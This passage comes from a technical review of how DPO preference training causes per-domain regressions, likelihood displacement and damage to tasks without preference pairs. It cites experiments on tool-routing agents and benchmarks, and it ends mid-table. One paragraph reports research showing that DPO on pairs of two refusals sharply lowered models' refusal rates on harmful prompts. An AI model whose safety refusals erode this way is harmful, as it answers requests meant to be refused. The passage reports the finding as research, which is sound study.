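The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of domains. In the dialogue study, each domain would then need a p-value below 1%. Using the unpaired standard errors, attractions (0.004%) and taxis (0.4%) pass, but restaurants (1.6%) do not. Holm's correction relaxes the threshold after each success, raising it to 1.67% for restaurants, which just pass. The evidence for the restaurant loss is therefore the weakest of the three. As Yuan notes, a developer who wants to claim that every domain held steady needs no such correction, because the claim already requires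 every domain to pass.

Developers can report the worst domain's change beside the average, so that gains elsewhere don't hide a loss. In the dialogue study, the worst domain's change was −12.2 and the average was −4.6. But the worst of several noisy scores tends to be low by chance. With five domains and standard errors of about three points, the worst would show a fall of roughly 3.5 points on average even if no domain had really changed.

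Kübler and colleagues therefore compare the largest standardised drop with the largest drops in simulations where each changed result is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. When they pooled all the questions, one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.11 points below the original (p = 0.21). The test on the largest drop gave p = 0.014, which suggests that the model got worse on one benchmark. But they tested many compressed models, so this result could be a false alarm.

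### Margins and rewards can mislead

A developer can also compute two measurements from the DPO loss, the margin and the chosen response's implicit reward, and average each over held-out pairs from each domain. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any answers, and it can reveal likelihood displacement before the developer runs the full tests. The averages have to be separate for each domain because an overall average can hide a problem in a small one. If 100 hotel pairs have an average chosen reward of +0.5 and ten taxi pairs have an average of −1.0, the overall average is +0.36, even though the chosen taxi responses have, on average, become less likely than they were under the reference model.

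The margin is the less trustworthy of the two, because it can grow even while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. In Yuan's runs, the margin rose to about 7 while the chosen reward stayed almost flat and accuracy on one task fell by 30 points. Measuring the margin on held-out pairs did not reveal the problem, since it averaged 6.98 there and 7.12 on the training pairs. Tang compared 16 DPO configurations and found that the agent improved when the chosen reward stayed positive but showed severe forgetting when it turned negative, even though the margins were larger in those cases.

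Even a rising chosen reward doesn't guarantee a right answer. Suppose the intent agent gives the correct tool a probability of 0.40, the rejected tool 0.25 and some third tool 0.30. After DPO, the probabilities are 0.42, 0.03 and 0.50. The margin and the chosen reward have both gone up, but an agent that picks the most probable tool now picks the wrong one. If a domain has no preference pairs, these measurements don't exist, so only testing the answers can show what happened to it.

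The model's numerical precision also affects the measured margins. Yuan measured margins up to 3.4 times larger when the base model ran in a compressed 4-bit format than in the usual 16-bit one, with the same trained weights added to both. Comparisons between domains or checkpoints should therefore use the same format.

### When the scoring program is at fault

In one of Yuan's tasks, the model had to extract a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a filing date from a passage. Partway through DPO, at the checkpoint where the margin first reached 3, accuracy under strict matching averaged 0.616 over the eight runs. Many of the errors were only differences in form, such as "1" for "Item 1", and accuracy at the same checkpoint was 0.988 when equivalent forms counted as correct.

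Whether strict matching is wrong depends on how the output is used. If the next program in a system accepts only "Item 1", an agent that starts writing "1" causes a real failure. But the model could still find the section, so more training examples of finding sections would have been the wrong remedy. Loosening a scorer after a bad result can also hide real failures. Yuan found the problem in pilot runs and settled on the new rule before the main experiment, in which six of the eight runs used new seeds.

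Singh found a similar effect without any training. Extracting the final answers from the same model outputs with a different rule raised measured accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 0.232 to 0.566. A change that large would obscure most effects of DPO, so the scores before and after DPO need to come from the same rule, and someone should read a sample of the answers newly marked wrong.

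### Gains and losses in a large open recipe

Mixed results also occur in large-scale training. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives benchmark scores for its "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, immediately before and after DPO. These are some of them:

| Benchmark | Skill | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
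| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 30.0 | 28.3 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 74.9 | 74.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, 11 of the 17 reported scores rose and 6 fell, and the average went up by 2.2 points. Scores on MATH and AIME moved in opposite directions, so even "mathematics" may be too broad a domain to track with one number.

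Each 7B score is the mean of three test runs. Across 14 models, the typical standard deviation between test runs was 0.88 points for IFEval, 0.29 for LiveCodeBench and 0.25 for MATH. The two-point falls on IFEval and MATH are larger than that noise would normally produce, though these figures don't include variation from the choice of questions or between training runs. The decline in instruction following is more believable than the fall on MATH because it appears on two benchmarks and at both model sizes, while the fall on MATH appears only in the smaller model.

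These scores do not establish imbalance as the cause, because they come from a single mixture of preference data, with no differently balanced run for comparison. A shortage of examples is not an obvious explanation either, because the data included about 22,900 prompts on following precise instructions, nearly as many as the 23,400 on coding, where scores mostly rose.

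## Why can a domain suffer when its responses are mostly on the rejected side?

If training rejects an attraction tool on hotel requests, the dialogue agent could become less likely to pick that tool when a traveller asks about a museum. A very small model shows how this could happen and what would prevent it.

### One bias per label

Suppose an agent gives every domain label k a score s_k(x) for each prompt x, and DPO can change only one number per label: a bias b_k, added to the label's score on all prompts alike. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities:

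$$\pi(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k(x) + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x) + b_j}}$$

All the biases start at zero. For a pair with chosen label c and rejected label r, both labels have the same denominator, so it cancels in the difference between their log-probabilities. The scores also cancel because the reference model has the same scores, so the margin is β(b_c − b_r).

At the first step every pair has weight ½, so each pair raises its chosen label's bias and lowers its rejected label's bias by the same amount. If label k appears C_k times as chosen and R_k times as rejected among N pairs, a gradient step with learning rate η changes its bias by

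$$\Delta b_k = \frac{\eta\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{C_k - R_k}{N}$$

The next table illustrates this with 100 invented pairs, assuming that training shifts each bias by four times the label's net share, (C_k − R_k)/N. The last two columns show one attraction request.

| Label | Chosen | Rejected | Net share | Bias shift | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 45 | 10 | +0.35 | +1.4 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
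| Train | 40 | 10 | +0.30 | +1.2 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Attraction | 5 | 30 | −0.25 | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Restaurant | 5 | 30 | −0.25 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Taxi | 5 | 20 | −0.15 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

An agent that picked the right tool now picks a hotel tool. (Extending the first step's direction over a whole run is reasonable here. With β at 0.1, the largest margin is only 0.24, so no pair's weight falls below 0.44.)

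The rejected side accounts for less than half of the damage, because Attraction's loss of 1.0 is smaller than Hotel's gain of 1.4. If only Attraction's bias had changed, Attraction would have ended at 0.36 and Hotel at 0.32, and the agent would still have chosen correctly. This supports the suspicion that the dialogue agent's trouble came partly from choosing hotels and trains too often.

The odds of Attraction over Hotel fall by a factor of e^2.4, about 11, so the agent keeps its confident Attraction answers and switches to Hotel only on requests where Attraction was originally less than 11 times as likely as Hotel. A shift like this would reduce a domain's accuracy without changing the answers to easy requests, as may have happened with attractions in the dialogue study.

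### When the push disappears

If every label is chosen as often as it is rejected, the gradient for the biases is zero at the start of training. Because the loss is convex in them, this starting point is already a minimum, and training never changes the biases. If a label appears only as a rejected response, no finite value of its bias minimizes the loss, so the bias keeps falling, ever more slowly, for as long as training lasts.

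Data Distribution Adaptation, the dialogue researchers' remedy, instead matches the rejected side to the SFT data. Suppose a developer kept the chosen labels in the table and changed only the rejected ones, to the rough SFT shares estimated earlier (15% for attractions and 28% for restaurants). Attraction's net share would improve from −0.25 to −0.10, but Restaurant's only from −0.25 to −0.23. In this model, the remedy removes the push only if the chosen side also has the SFT proportions.

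When an agent picks attraction tools too often, many of its errors will be attraction tools chosen wrongly, and lowering its bias toward them is a sensible correction. But pairs built from errors leave out every attraction request that the agent got right, so nothing in the loss keeps the correction from going too far.

### From shared biases to similar prompts

Real language models can also learn changes that apply to some prompts and not to others. A model might learn to reject attraction tools on hotel requests and leave museum requests alone. Razin and colleagues derived a formula that covers this case. For responses of a single token (a word or part of a word), the log-probability of token z on prompt x changes at a rate that includes the sum

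$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(\mathbb{1}[z = c_i] - \mathbb{1}[z = r_i]\big)\,\langle h_x, h_{x_i}\rangle$$

c_i and r_i are the chosen and rejected tokens of pair i, w_i is a positive weight that depends on the pair's margin, and 𝟙 equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The vector h_x is the hidden embedding of the prompt x, the list of numbers from which the network predicts the next token. The inner product ⟨h_x, h_{x_i}⟩ is large when the model represents the two prompts similarly. The sum is again a count of times chosen minus times rejected, except that pairs whose prompts are similar to x count for more. If all prompts were equally similar, it would reduce to the shared bias.

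Similarity therefore determines how much one domain's rejections affect another. In the invented data, the five pairs with Attraction on the chosen side come from attraction requests, and the 30 with Attraction on the rejected side come from other requests. Suppose an attraction request has similarity 1 to other attraction requests and ρ to everything else. At the start of training, the net push on Attraction is then proportional to 5 − 30ρ, which is negative when ρ is above one sixth. With five rejections instead of 30, it would be positive for any ρ below 1. Equal counts are therefore a stricter condition than a real model needs if it can tell the domains apart.

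Razin and colleagues found that inner products between prompts in the same data set were almost always positive. For three models and one set of statements about whether ends justify means, all of them were. They didn't compare prompts from different domains, so ρ is unknown for a system like the dialogue agent. The derivation also treats hidden embeddings as numbers that training can adjust freely, but in a real network they all come from shared layers.

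A preference pair can lower a label's probability even if it doesn't include that label. For the attraction request in the table, training on a similar prompt with a pair that prefers Hotel to Taxi lowers Attraction's probability a quarter as much as training with a pair that prefers Hotel to Attraction. Hotel starts out more likely than Taxi on that request, so it gains more probability than Taxi loses, and the difference comes from the other labels, including Attraction.

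### Does DPO push harder on rejected responses?

The dialogue researchers had a different theoretical reason to concentrate on the rejected side. Duanyu Feng and colleagues write x₁ for the chosen response's probability divided by its reference probability, and x₂ for the same ratio on the rejected side. The loss on a pair becomes −log(x₁^β/(x₁^β + x₂^β)), and its slopes with respect to the two ratios satisfy

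$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_1}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

Training is supposed to make x₁ larger than 1 and x₂ smaller than 1. The slope is then steeper on the rejected side, and the difference grows as training succeeds. This is the basis for their claim that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones.

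But training changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting parameters that change the scores going into the softmax. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate that if the scores of different responses move independently, a DPO step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one by equal amounts. In the earlier example, the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02. If each score moves by 0.1, the chosen response rises to 0.1096 and the rejected one falls to 0.0179. The rejected response changes slightly more in proportion (10.3% against 9.6%), but the chosen response gains more than four times as much probability as the rejected one loses.

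The asymmetry becomes large when the chosen response already has a probability near 1. If the chosen response starts at 0.90 and the rejected one at 0.02, the same step raises the first by 1% and cuts the second by 17%, mainly because a probability of 0.90 has little room to grow. *AdaDPO* acknowledges that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities and that the imbalance exists only in probabilities and their ratios. The asymmetry doesn't imply that an appearance on the rejected side should count for more than one on the chosen side. In the shared-bias model they count equally, so a remedy based only on rejected responses ignores half of what drives the push.

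Ma and colleagues derive a similar net count in a different way. For a fixed prompt, they give each response a weight, w_i, equal to its wins minus its losses, with each comparison counting for less once the model ranks it correctly. A response gains probability if its w_i exceeds the probability-weighted average of w_i over all responses. The table's biases behave the same way, with labels in place of responses.

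They call gradient imbalance the root cause of DPO's limitations, but their analysis can't support a claim that strong because it assumes that changing one response's score barely affects the others. Real responses to the same prompt often share words and meaning, and when they do, even the chosen response can lose probability.

### When the chosen response falls too

Razin and colleagues produced likelihood displacement without any imbalance between domains. In each run, they gave a model one statement to agree or disagree with and trained it with DPO on a single pair of one-word answers. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different statements, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability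 of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose.

Displacement is called benign when probability moves from the chosen response to others that are about as good, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. In one benign case, training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, as probability moved to other spellings of "yes".

Part of the explanation lies in the output vectors, one per token, that the model compares with a prompt's hidden embedding to get its scores. DPO moves the embedding toward the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose that the vectors have two coordinates, disagreement and brevity, with "No" at (3, 1), "Never" at (4, −1) and "Yes" at (−3, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2), which points toward brevity and away from disagreement. Its inner product is −6 with "Never",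 −1 with "No" and +5 with "Yes", so the step favours "Yes" most. (The chosen token also gets a direct push upward, and it loses probability only when that push is too weak.)

Longer responses add a second source of displacement, which Razin and colleagues measure with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

H_c is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is the inner product of H_c and H_r minus the squared norm of H_c. If H_c is (2, 1), a rejected response at (2, 2) scores 6 − 5 = 1, and one at (−1, 2) scores 0 − 5 = −5. The first pair is more similar, so training on it should lower the chosen response's probability more. Long rejected responses also tend to score high, because nearly all the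 inner products between embeddings are positive, and another version of the score corrects for length.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking of a general preference data set. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall, so developers who look for risky pairs by comparing only the wording could miss many of them.

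The most serious case involved safety. Razin and colleagues collected prompts that a model should refuse, had each model write two responses to each prompt, and used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the models to prefer one refusal over another.

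Label counts would not have predicted the drop in refusals. Pairs of two refusals add equally to both sides, and whenever only one response in a pair was a refusal, it was the chosen one. The net count for refusals was therefore positive, so the shared-bias model would predict more of them. Razin and colleagues also trained on the two-refusal pairs alone, where the net count is exactly zero, and refusals still fell. Balancing how often each category appears on the two sides can remove one cause of regression, but a domain can still regress if its pairs have too little contrast.

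### The squeezing effect and an objection to it

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) studied the half of a DPO update that lowers the rejected response's probability. Because of the softmax, this step also raises every other response's score in proportion to its current probability. Most of the lost probability therefore goes to whichever response was already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

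Applying such a step to Taxi alone, with a step size of 2, changes the table's pre-DPO values for the attraction request. Attraction rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and Taxi falls from 0.05 to 0.003. Hotel also falls, from 0.20 to 0.12, although the update wasn't about hotels. This would help when the leading label is right, but it would make the error worse when the leading label is wrong and the correct one is a distant second.

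Ren and Sutherland proved the effect for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and then looked for signs of it in language models. They tracked many kinds of response to the training prompts, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected answers, and found that none became more likely during DPO. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), reports consistent trends in models from 410 million to about 3 billion parameters. Both works report response probabilities but no scores by domain.

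Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the whole explanation of likelihood displacement. DPO also raises the chosen response, which moves all the other scores in the opposite direction from lowering the rejected one. In the simple setting that Ren and Sutherland analyse, with one-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding, these two side effects cancel exactly, so only the chosen and rejected scores move, as in the shared-bias model. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen response then never loses probability. Its probability can fall only if the hidden embedding also changes.

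The objection is right about the simple setting, but in a longer response the model predicts the chosen and rejected tokens from different preceding words, so the two side effects needn't cancel and some squeezing could remain. Ren and Sutherland make a similar point about the complications of real training and regard the two accounts as compatible. The terms are not interchangeable, though *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as two names for one phenomenon. It traces squeezing to the updates on rejected answers, which enlarge the model's errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It proposes an optimiser that avoids sharp regions.

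According to Ren and Sutherland, squeezing is worst when the rejected response was already very unlikely, which can easily happen when another model wrote it. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) varied who wrote the chosen and rejected answers to a set of mathematics problems. The "outside" chosen answers were the data set's own solutions, and the "outside" rejected answers came from an older, weaker model. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two mathematics tests.

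| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Baichuan2 13B | Baichuan2 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Outside | Model's own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model's own | Outside | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The smaller model's score fell four to five points after training whenever the rejected answers came from outside, which fits the prediction. The larger model didn't follow this pattern, and it gained two points when both the chosen and rejected answers came from outside. The outside answers also differed in quality and style, so their low probability may not have caused the losses. Every pair was about mathematics, so these results show that the source of the rejected responses can matter even within one domain.

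Yan and colleagues also built a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while two responses that appeared in no preference pair gained probability. However, the network went through its data up to 2,000 times, and they note that real DPO runs typically make one pass.

### Changing the loss or removing pairs

One common protection is to add an SFT term, −λ log π(y_c) with constant λ > 0, to the loss on each pair. Razin and colleagues prove that, when training on a single pair, this term always pushes up the probability of the chosen response. In their refusal experiment, it stopped refusals from falling.

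Side imbalance is harder to fix with this method because the SFT term protects only the responses it includes. In the invented data, 85 of the 100 chosen labels are Hotel or Train. An SFT term on those labels would probably strengthen the push toward hotels and trains, and it wouldn't protect attraction requests that the agent already handles well. A term computed on a sample of the original SFT data should work better because it would include such requests. Yuan's training runs included an SFT term, and accuracy still fell.

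Developers can also weaken the push on rejected responses. Yan and colleagues used separate values of β for chosen and rejected responses, keeping the chosen value at 0.1 and lowering the rejected one. On a poem-writing task, lowering it below about 0.08 did not consistently improve results, and they warn that very low values make DPO behave like SFT. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the update only when a rejected response has already become very unlikely.

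Neither change would fix the imbalance in the table, because the chosen labels are too uneven to correct by adjusting the rejected side alone. Halving the weight of the rejected side narrows the gap between Hotel's and Attraction's net shares only from 0.60 to 0.50. Ignoring the rejected side leaves a gap of 0.40, and with the same factor of four the agent would still choose Hotel for the attraction request.

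*AdaDPO* strengthens the chosen side instead, multiplying β there by the ratio by which the model has come to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, up to a limit of 2. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a problem in which the penalty for leaving the reference model applies only to responses in the data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best solution to that problem cuts every response in the data to at most 37% (1/e) of its reference probability. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of each response's current probability to its reference probability. A chosen response whose probability has halved therefore gets twice the β, which counteracts the fall.

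Both methods have had some success, but the published results don't show whether they protect weak domains. *AdaDPO* beat ordinary DPO on one general test of chat quality in 13 of 16 settings, and the best runs of the two methods were about level on two other tests. One of these, MT-Bench, covers eight categories of question, but the results give only the overall score. Pipano and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and found less displacement, with performance comparable to DPO's on general benchmarks.

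Filtering removes the pairs that harm training without changing the loss. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate more than DPO with an SFT term did on the full data. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more. The method therefore discarded at least 85% of the data, mostly pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers. They leave open whether filtering would help with general instruction following.

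Applying a single CHES threshold to a data set with several domains could create a new imbalance. In some domains, responses tend to be similar. Two slot-filling answers, for example, may differ by only one value. These domains could lose nearly all their pairs while others kept most of theirs. Filtering within each domain would preserve each domain's share of the data, but it would also keep some high-scoring pairs in the domains where similar responses are common.

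## What happens to tasks that the preference data leaves out?

DPO can change a model's performance on a task that has no preference pairs, because all tasks share the same parameters. In the experiments below, accuracy fell 30 points on one omitted task and barely changed on another, while performance improved in some domains without pairs.

### How an update reaches other prompts

A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction that raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. To a first approximation, the log-probability of any response y to any other prompt x′ then changes by

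$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle v(y, x'),\; v(y_c, x) - v(y_r, x)\big\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, σ(−m) is the pair's weight, and v(y, x) is the gradient of log π_θ(y | x), which shows how much each parameter affects that log-probability. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the difference on the right is (2, 1). A response whose own gradient is (1, 1) gains probability, because the inner product is 3. A response with gradient (1, −2) stays where it was, and one with gradient (−1, 0) loses.

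Ren and Sutherland split this kind of change into three factors. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with models that refuse harmless requests, restates the result for a single token:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; A(x')\; K(x', x)\; G(x, y)$$

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores on the training prompt. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the product of the two prompts' tables of derivatives, which show how much each score depends on each parameter. It therefore measures how far the prompts rely on the same parameters. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same split to DPO on vision-language models, where G has one part from the chosen response and one from the rejected response.

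Swapping the two prompts only transposes K, so if training on style questions disturbs routing, training on routing would also disturb style. But when only one of the two tasks has preference pairs, its updates affect the other task, which has no updates of its own to offset them. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland also found that one prompt's relative influence on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If that holds for DPO, a developer could in principle estimate K before training to identify which omitted tasks are most exposed to this influence.

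### One pair at a time, then all together

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested directly for spillover. They collected four responses to each of 64 prompts: a chosen one, a rejected one, a paraphrase of the chosen one, and an independent response with a different meaning and style.

First they took one gradient step on a single pair, recorded how the probabilities of the four responses to its prompt had changed, and restored the original model before the next pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The probability of the independent response hardly changed, but the paraphrase became more likely even though it appeared in no pair. Then they took one step on all the pairs together, and many of the chosen responses became less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

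Small effects can add up to this result. Suppose a preference pair raises the log-probability of its own chosen response by 0.010, and each of the other 63 pairs lowers it by 0.0002. The net change is 0.010 − 0.0126 = −0.0026, a small decrease. Responses for a task with no pairs would get the 63 small decreases without the increase.

The test doesn't separate interference between pairs from the effect of a larger step. As Kim and colleagues write the joint update, it sums all the gradients at the same learning rate, so the step can be many times longer than a step on one pair. A long step can overshoot and lower the probability of a chosen response even without interference. Dividing the learning rate by 64 would have distinguished the two effects. Every prompt in the test also had its own pair, so the result shows interference between prompts but not what happens to an omitted task.

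Kim and colleagues also state a theorem in which a response that never appears in the data keeps its probability. The formula behind it includes each response's own gradient but omits the inner products between the gradients of different responses, so it effectively assumes that training on one response doesn't affect the others. In their own experiment, however, the probabilities of paraphrases that were absent from the data did change, which they attribute to correlations in meaning.

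Kim and colleagues' larger training runs give a rough idea of what can happen to other skills. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two rounds on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs. For the second round, they replaced the chosen responses with the first-round model's highest-scoring responses. From the first round to the second, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.6% on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, and from 80.8% to 77.0% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 55.2% to 57.1%. Kim and colleagues call general performance "largely stable", which is hard to reconcile with the fall on IFEval. However, UltraFeedback covers many kinds of request, so the pairs may have included these skills.

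### Two omitted tasks and one included task

Yuan ran the most detailed study of tasks without preference pairs, using an assistant that answers questions about the reports US companies file with the financial regulator. Yuan trained the model, Qwen3.5-4B, with SFT on 862 examples and then with DPO on 549 preference pairs.

Of these pairs, 378 concerned style. The chosen response was an analytical answer of about 200 words, and the rejected one was the same answer cut to about 90 words, with the numbers, dates and section references removed. The other 171 pairs concerned tool calls, which are short JSON commands that request data from another program. In these pairs, the rejected response had the right arguments but the wrong tool name.

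In the style pairs, chosen answers were twice as long as rejected ones, so a model could have learned to favour the chosen answers based on length alone. Yuan therefore divided each response's log-probability by the number of tokens in the response (length normalisation). The loss also included an SFT term on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.5, and β was 0.5. Training changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters, in small matrices added to eight of its 32 layers.

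Each task had 160 test questions:

- Routing: label a request with one of five categories, such as `FILING_DIFF`.
- Tool calls: write the JSON command that answers a request.
- Extraction: read a passage and return a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a filing date, also in JSON.

Yuan's analysis plan, fixed before six of the eight runs, allowed for two outcomes: all three tasks would stay within five points of their starting scores, or the damage would differ by task.

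| Task | Preference pairs | SFT examples | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | Change | Range over eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 0 | 130 | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 | −45.0 to −16.9 |
| Tool calls | 171 | 276 | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 | −6.3 to −1.9 |
| Extraction | 0 | 0 | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.55 | −3.8 to +2.5 |

The preference data had no pairs for routing or extraction. Routing fell from 150 correct answers out of 160 to about 102, but extraction passed the equivalence test. A developer who looked only for gaps in coverage would have wrongly flagged extraction along with routing.

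The tool-call result suggests that preference data can include a task without covering all the ways a model can get it wrong. Of the 45 new errors over the eight runs, only 7 were wrong tool names, and 6 of those came from a single run. In 35, the tool was right but the ticker was wrong, and the preference pairs had never contrasted a right ticker with a wrong one. The pairs may even have made ticker errors more likely. Each rejected call contained the correct arguments, so DPO lowered the probability of a correct ticker after a wrong tool name, and some of that effect could have carried over to calls with the right name. Yuan did no run without the 171 pairs, so it is unknown whether they prevented any errors.

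### How the routing damage developed

Yuan saved each model at step 20, at the end of training, and when its average margin first reached 1, 3 and 5. The figures are means over the eight runs.

| Checkpoint | Margin | Correct (%) | Invalid label (%) | Valid but wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 0.75 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| Margin 1 | 1.09 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| Margin 3 | 3.12 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
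| Margin 5 | 5.13 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| Final (step 180) | 6.73 | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

Accuracy had already dropped by 8.6 points after 20 steps, when the model had trained on only 160 pairs. Part of the drop may have come from starting at the full learning rate, since Yuan used no warm-up.

Around a margin of 3, the model began to invent labels such as `TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2`, which has the capitals and underscores of a real label but isn't one of the five. Invented labels later became less common, but the model chose the wrong real label steadily more often until the end, so the small recovery in accuracy came entirely from better-formed answers. The amount of recovery varied widely between runs. Six of the eight runs had their lowest accuracy at the margin-3 checkpoint, and final accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%.

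Software can force a model to output one of five permitted labels. Even if that had replaced every invented label with the correct one, final accuracy would have been 74.2%, almost 20 points below where it began, so most of the lasting loss came from choosing the wrong permitted label.

### Why routing and not extraction?

Yuan suggests that the damage depends on how badly a task's format conflicts with the dominant preference. About 69% of the pairs favoured long prose, and these pairs built up 3.65 times as much total margin as the tool-call pairs. Of the three tasks, routing is the least like prose, because its answer is a label of three to six tokens. Tool calls had some pairs of their own, and Yuan thinks extraction differs from the preferred style without conflicting with it.

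The idea fits the order of the three results, but the errors don't look like a drift toward prose. The model kept writing short labels in capitals, and by the end most of its mistakes were valid but wrong labels. Yuan also didn't measure format mismatch, and it isn't obvious why one kind of JSON output should conflict with long answers more than another. The order of the two JSON tasks is also less certain, since extraction lost less than tool calls in only six of the eight runs. Yuan presents the explanation as a hypothesis that three tasks are too few to test.

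Familiar material may have helped with extraction. At least 81 of the 160 extraction questions shared a company and section with a filing used for a preference pair, while no routing question did. But familiar names alone can't be enough. At least 131 of the tool-call questions used a ticker that also appeared in the preference data, yet wrong tickers were the main error on that task.

The style pairs may have helped extraction in another way. Their chosen responses kept section references and dates that the rejected ones had lost, and an extraction answer consists largely of a section reference and a date. If so, extraction benefited from this contrast even though none of the pairs were in its own format.

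Another possibility is that DPO overwrote skills learned in SFT more easily than skills from the model's original training, because it kept training the same small matrices that SFT had trained and left the original parameters frozen. The SFT data included routing and tool calls but not extraction, so the model's skill at extraction must have come mostly from its original training. The tool-call pairs might have limited the decline in tool calling. Testing the original model on all three tasks would show how much each one had depended on SFT.

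A drop in the probability of the correct answer doesn't by itself determine whether accuracy falls. The average probability per token of the correct answer fell to 86% of its earlier value for extraction, 35% for tool calls and 23% for routing, yet accuracy on tool calls hardly fell. Yuan suggests that a rigid format with several required fields makes it harder for a wrong answer to become more likely than the right one. On extraction, the log-probability of plausible wrong answers fell two to three and a half times as much as that of correct ones, so the correct answers remained more likely.

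It is also unclear which part of the loss hurt routing. Nearly all of the margin came from rejected responses, whose probability per token fell by a factor of about a million. But the SFT term also trained the model on long prose in most batches, which could have hurt routing too. A run without that term would help separate the two effects. Runs with fewer style pairs, or with a few dozen routing pairs, would show more about the effect of balance, but Yuan did neither. The results come from one small model, with synthetic pairs that were easy to tell apart.

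### Training in one domain and testing in another

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used larger models and more natural data. They trained on preference pairs from one domain and tested in another for which they had no human preference labels. In one task, the pairs concerned summaries of Reddit posts and the test domain was news articles. In a second, the pairs came from an engineering forum and the test domain was a cooking forum. In a third, the two domains were requests about cybercrime and requests about violence.

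The models were Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. For the first two tasks, another model compared each output with a human-written one, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won. The table gives win rates just before and after DPO on pairs from the first domain only. "Both" means the earlier SFT stage used examples from both domains.

| Task and model | SFT data | Domain with pairs: before | After | Domain without pairs: before | After |
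|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama | Reddit | 59.6 | 89.9 | 36.1 | 58.1 |
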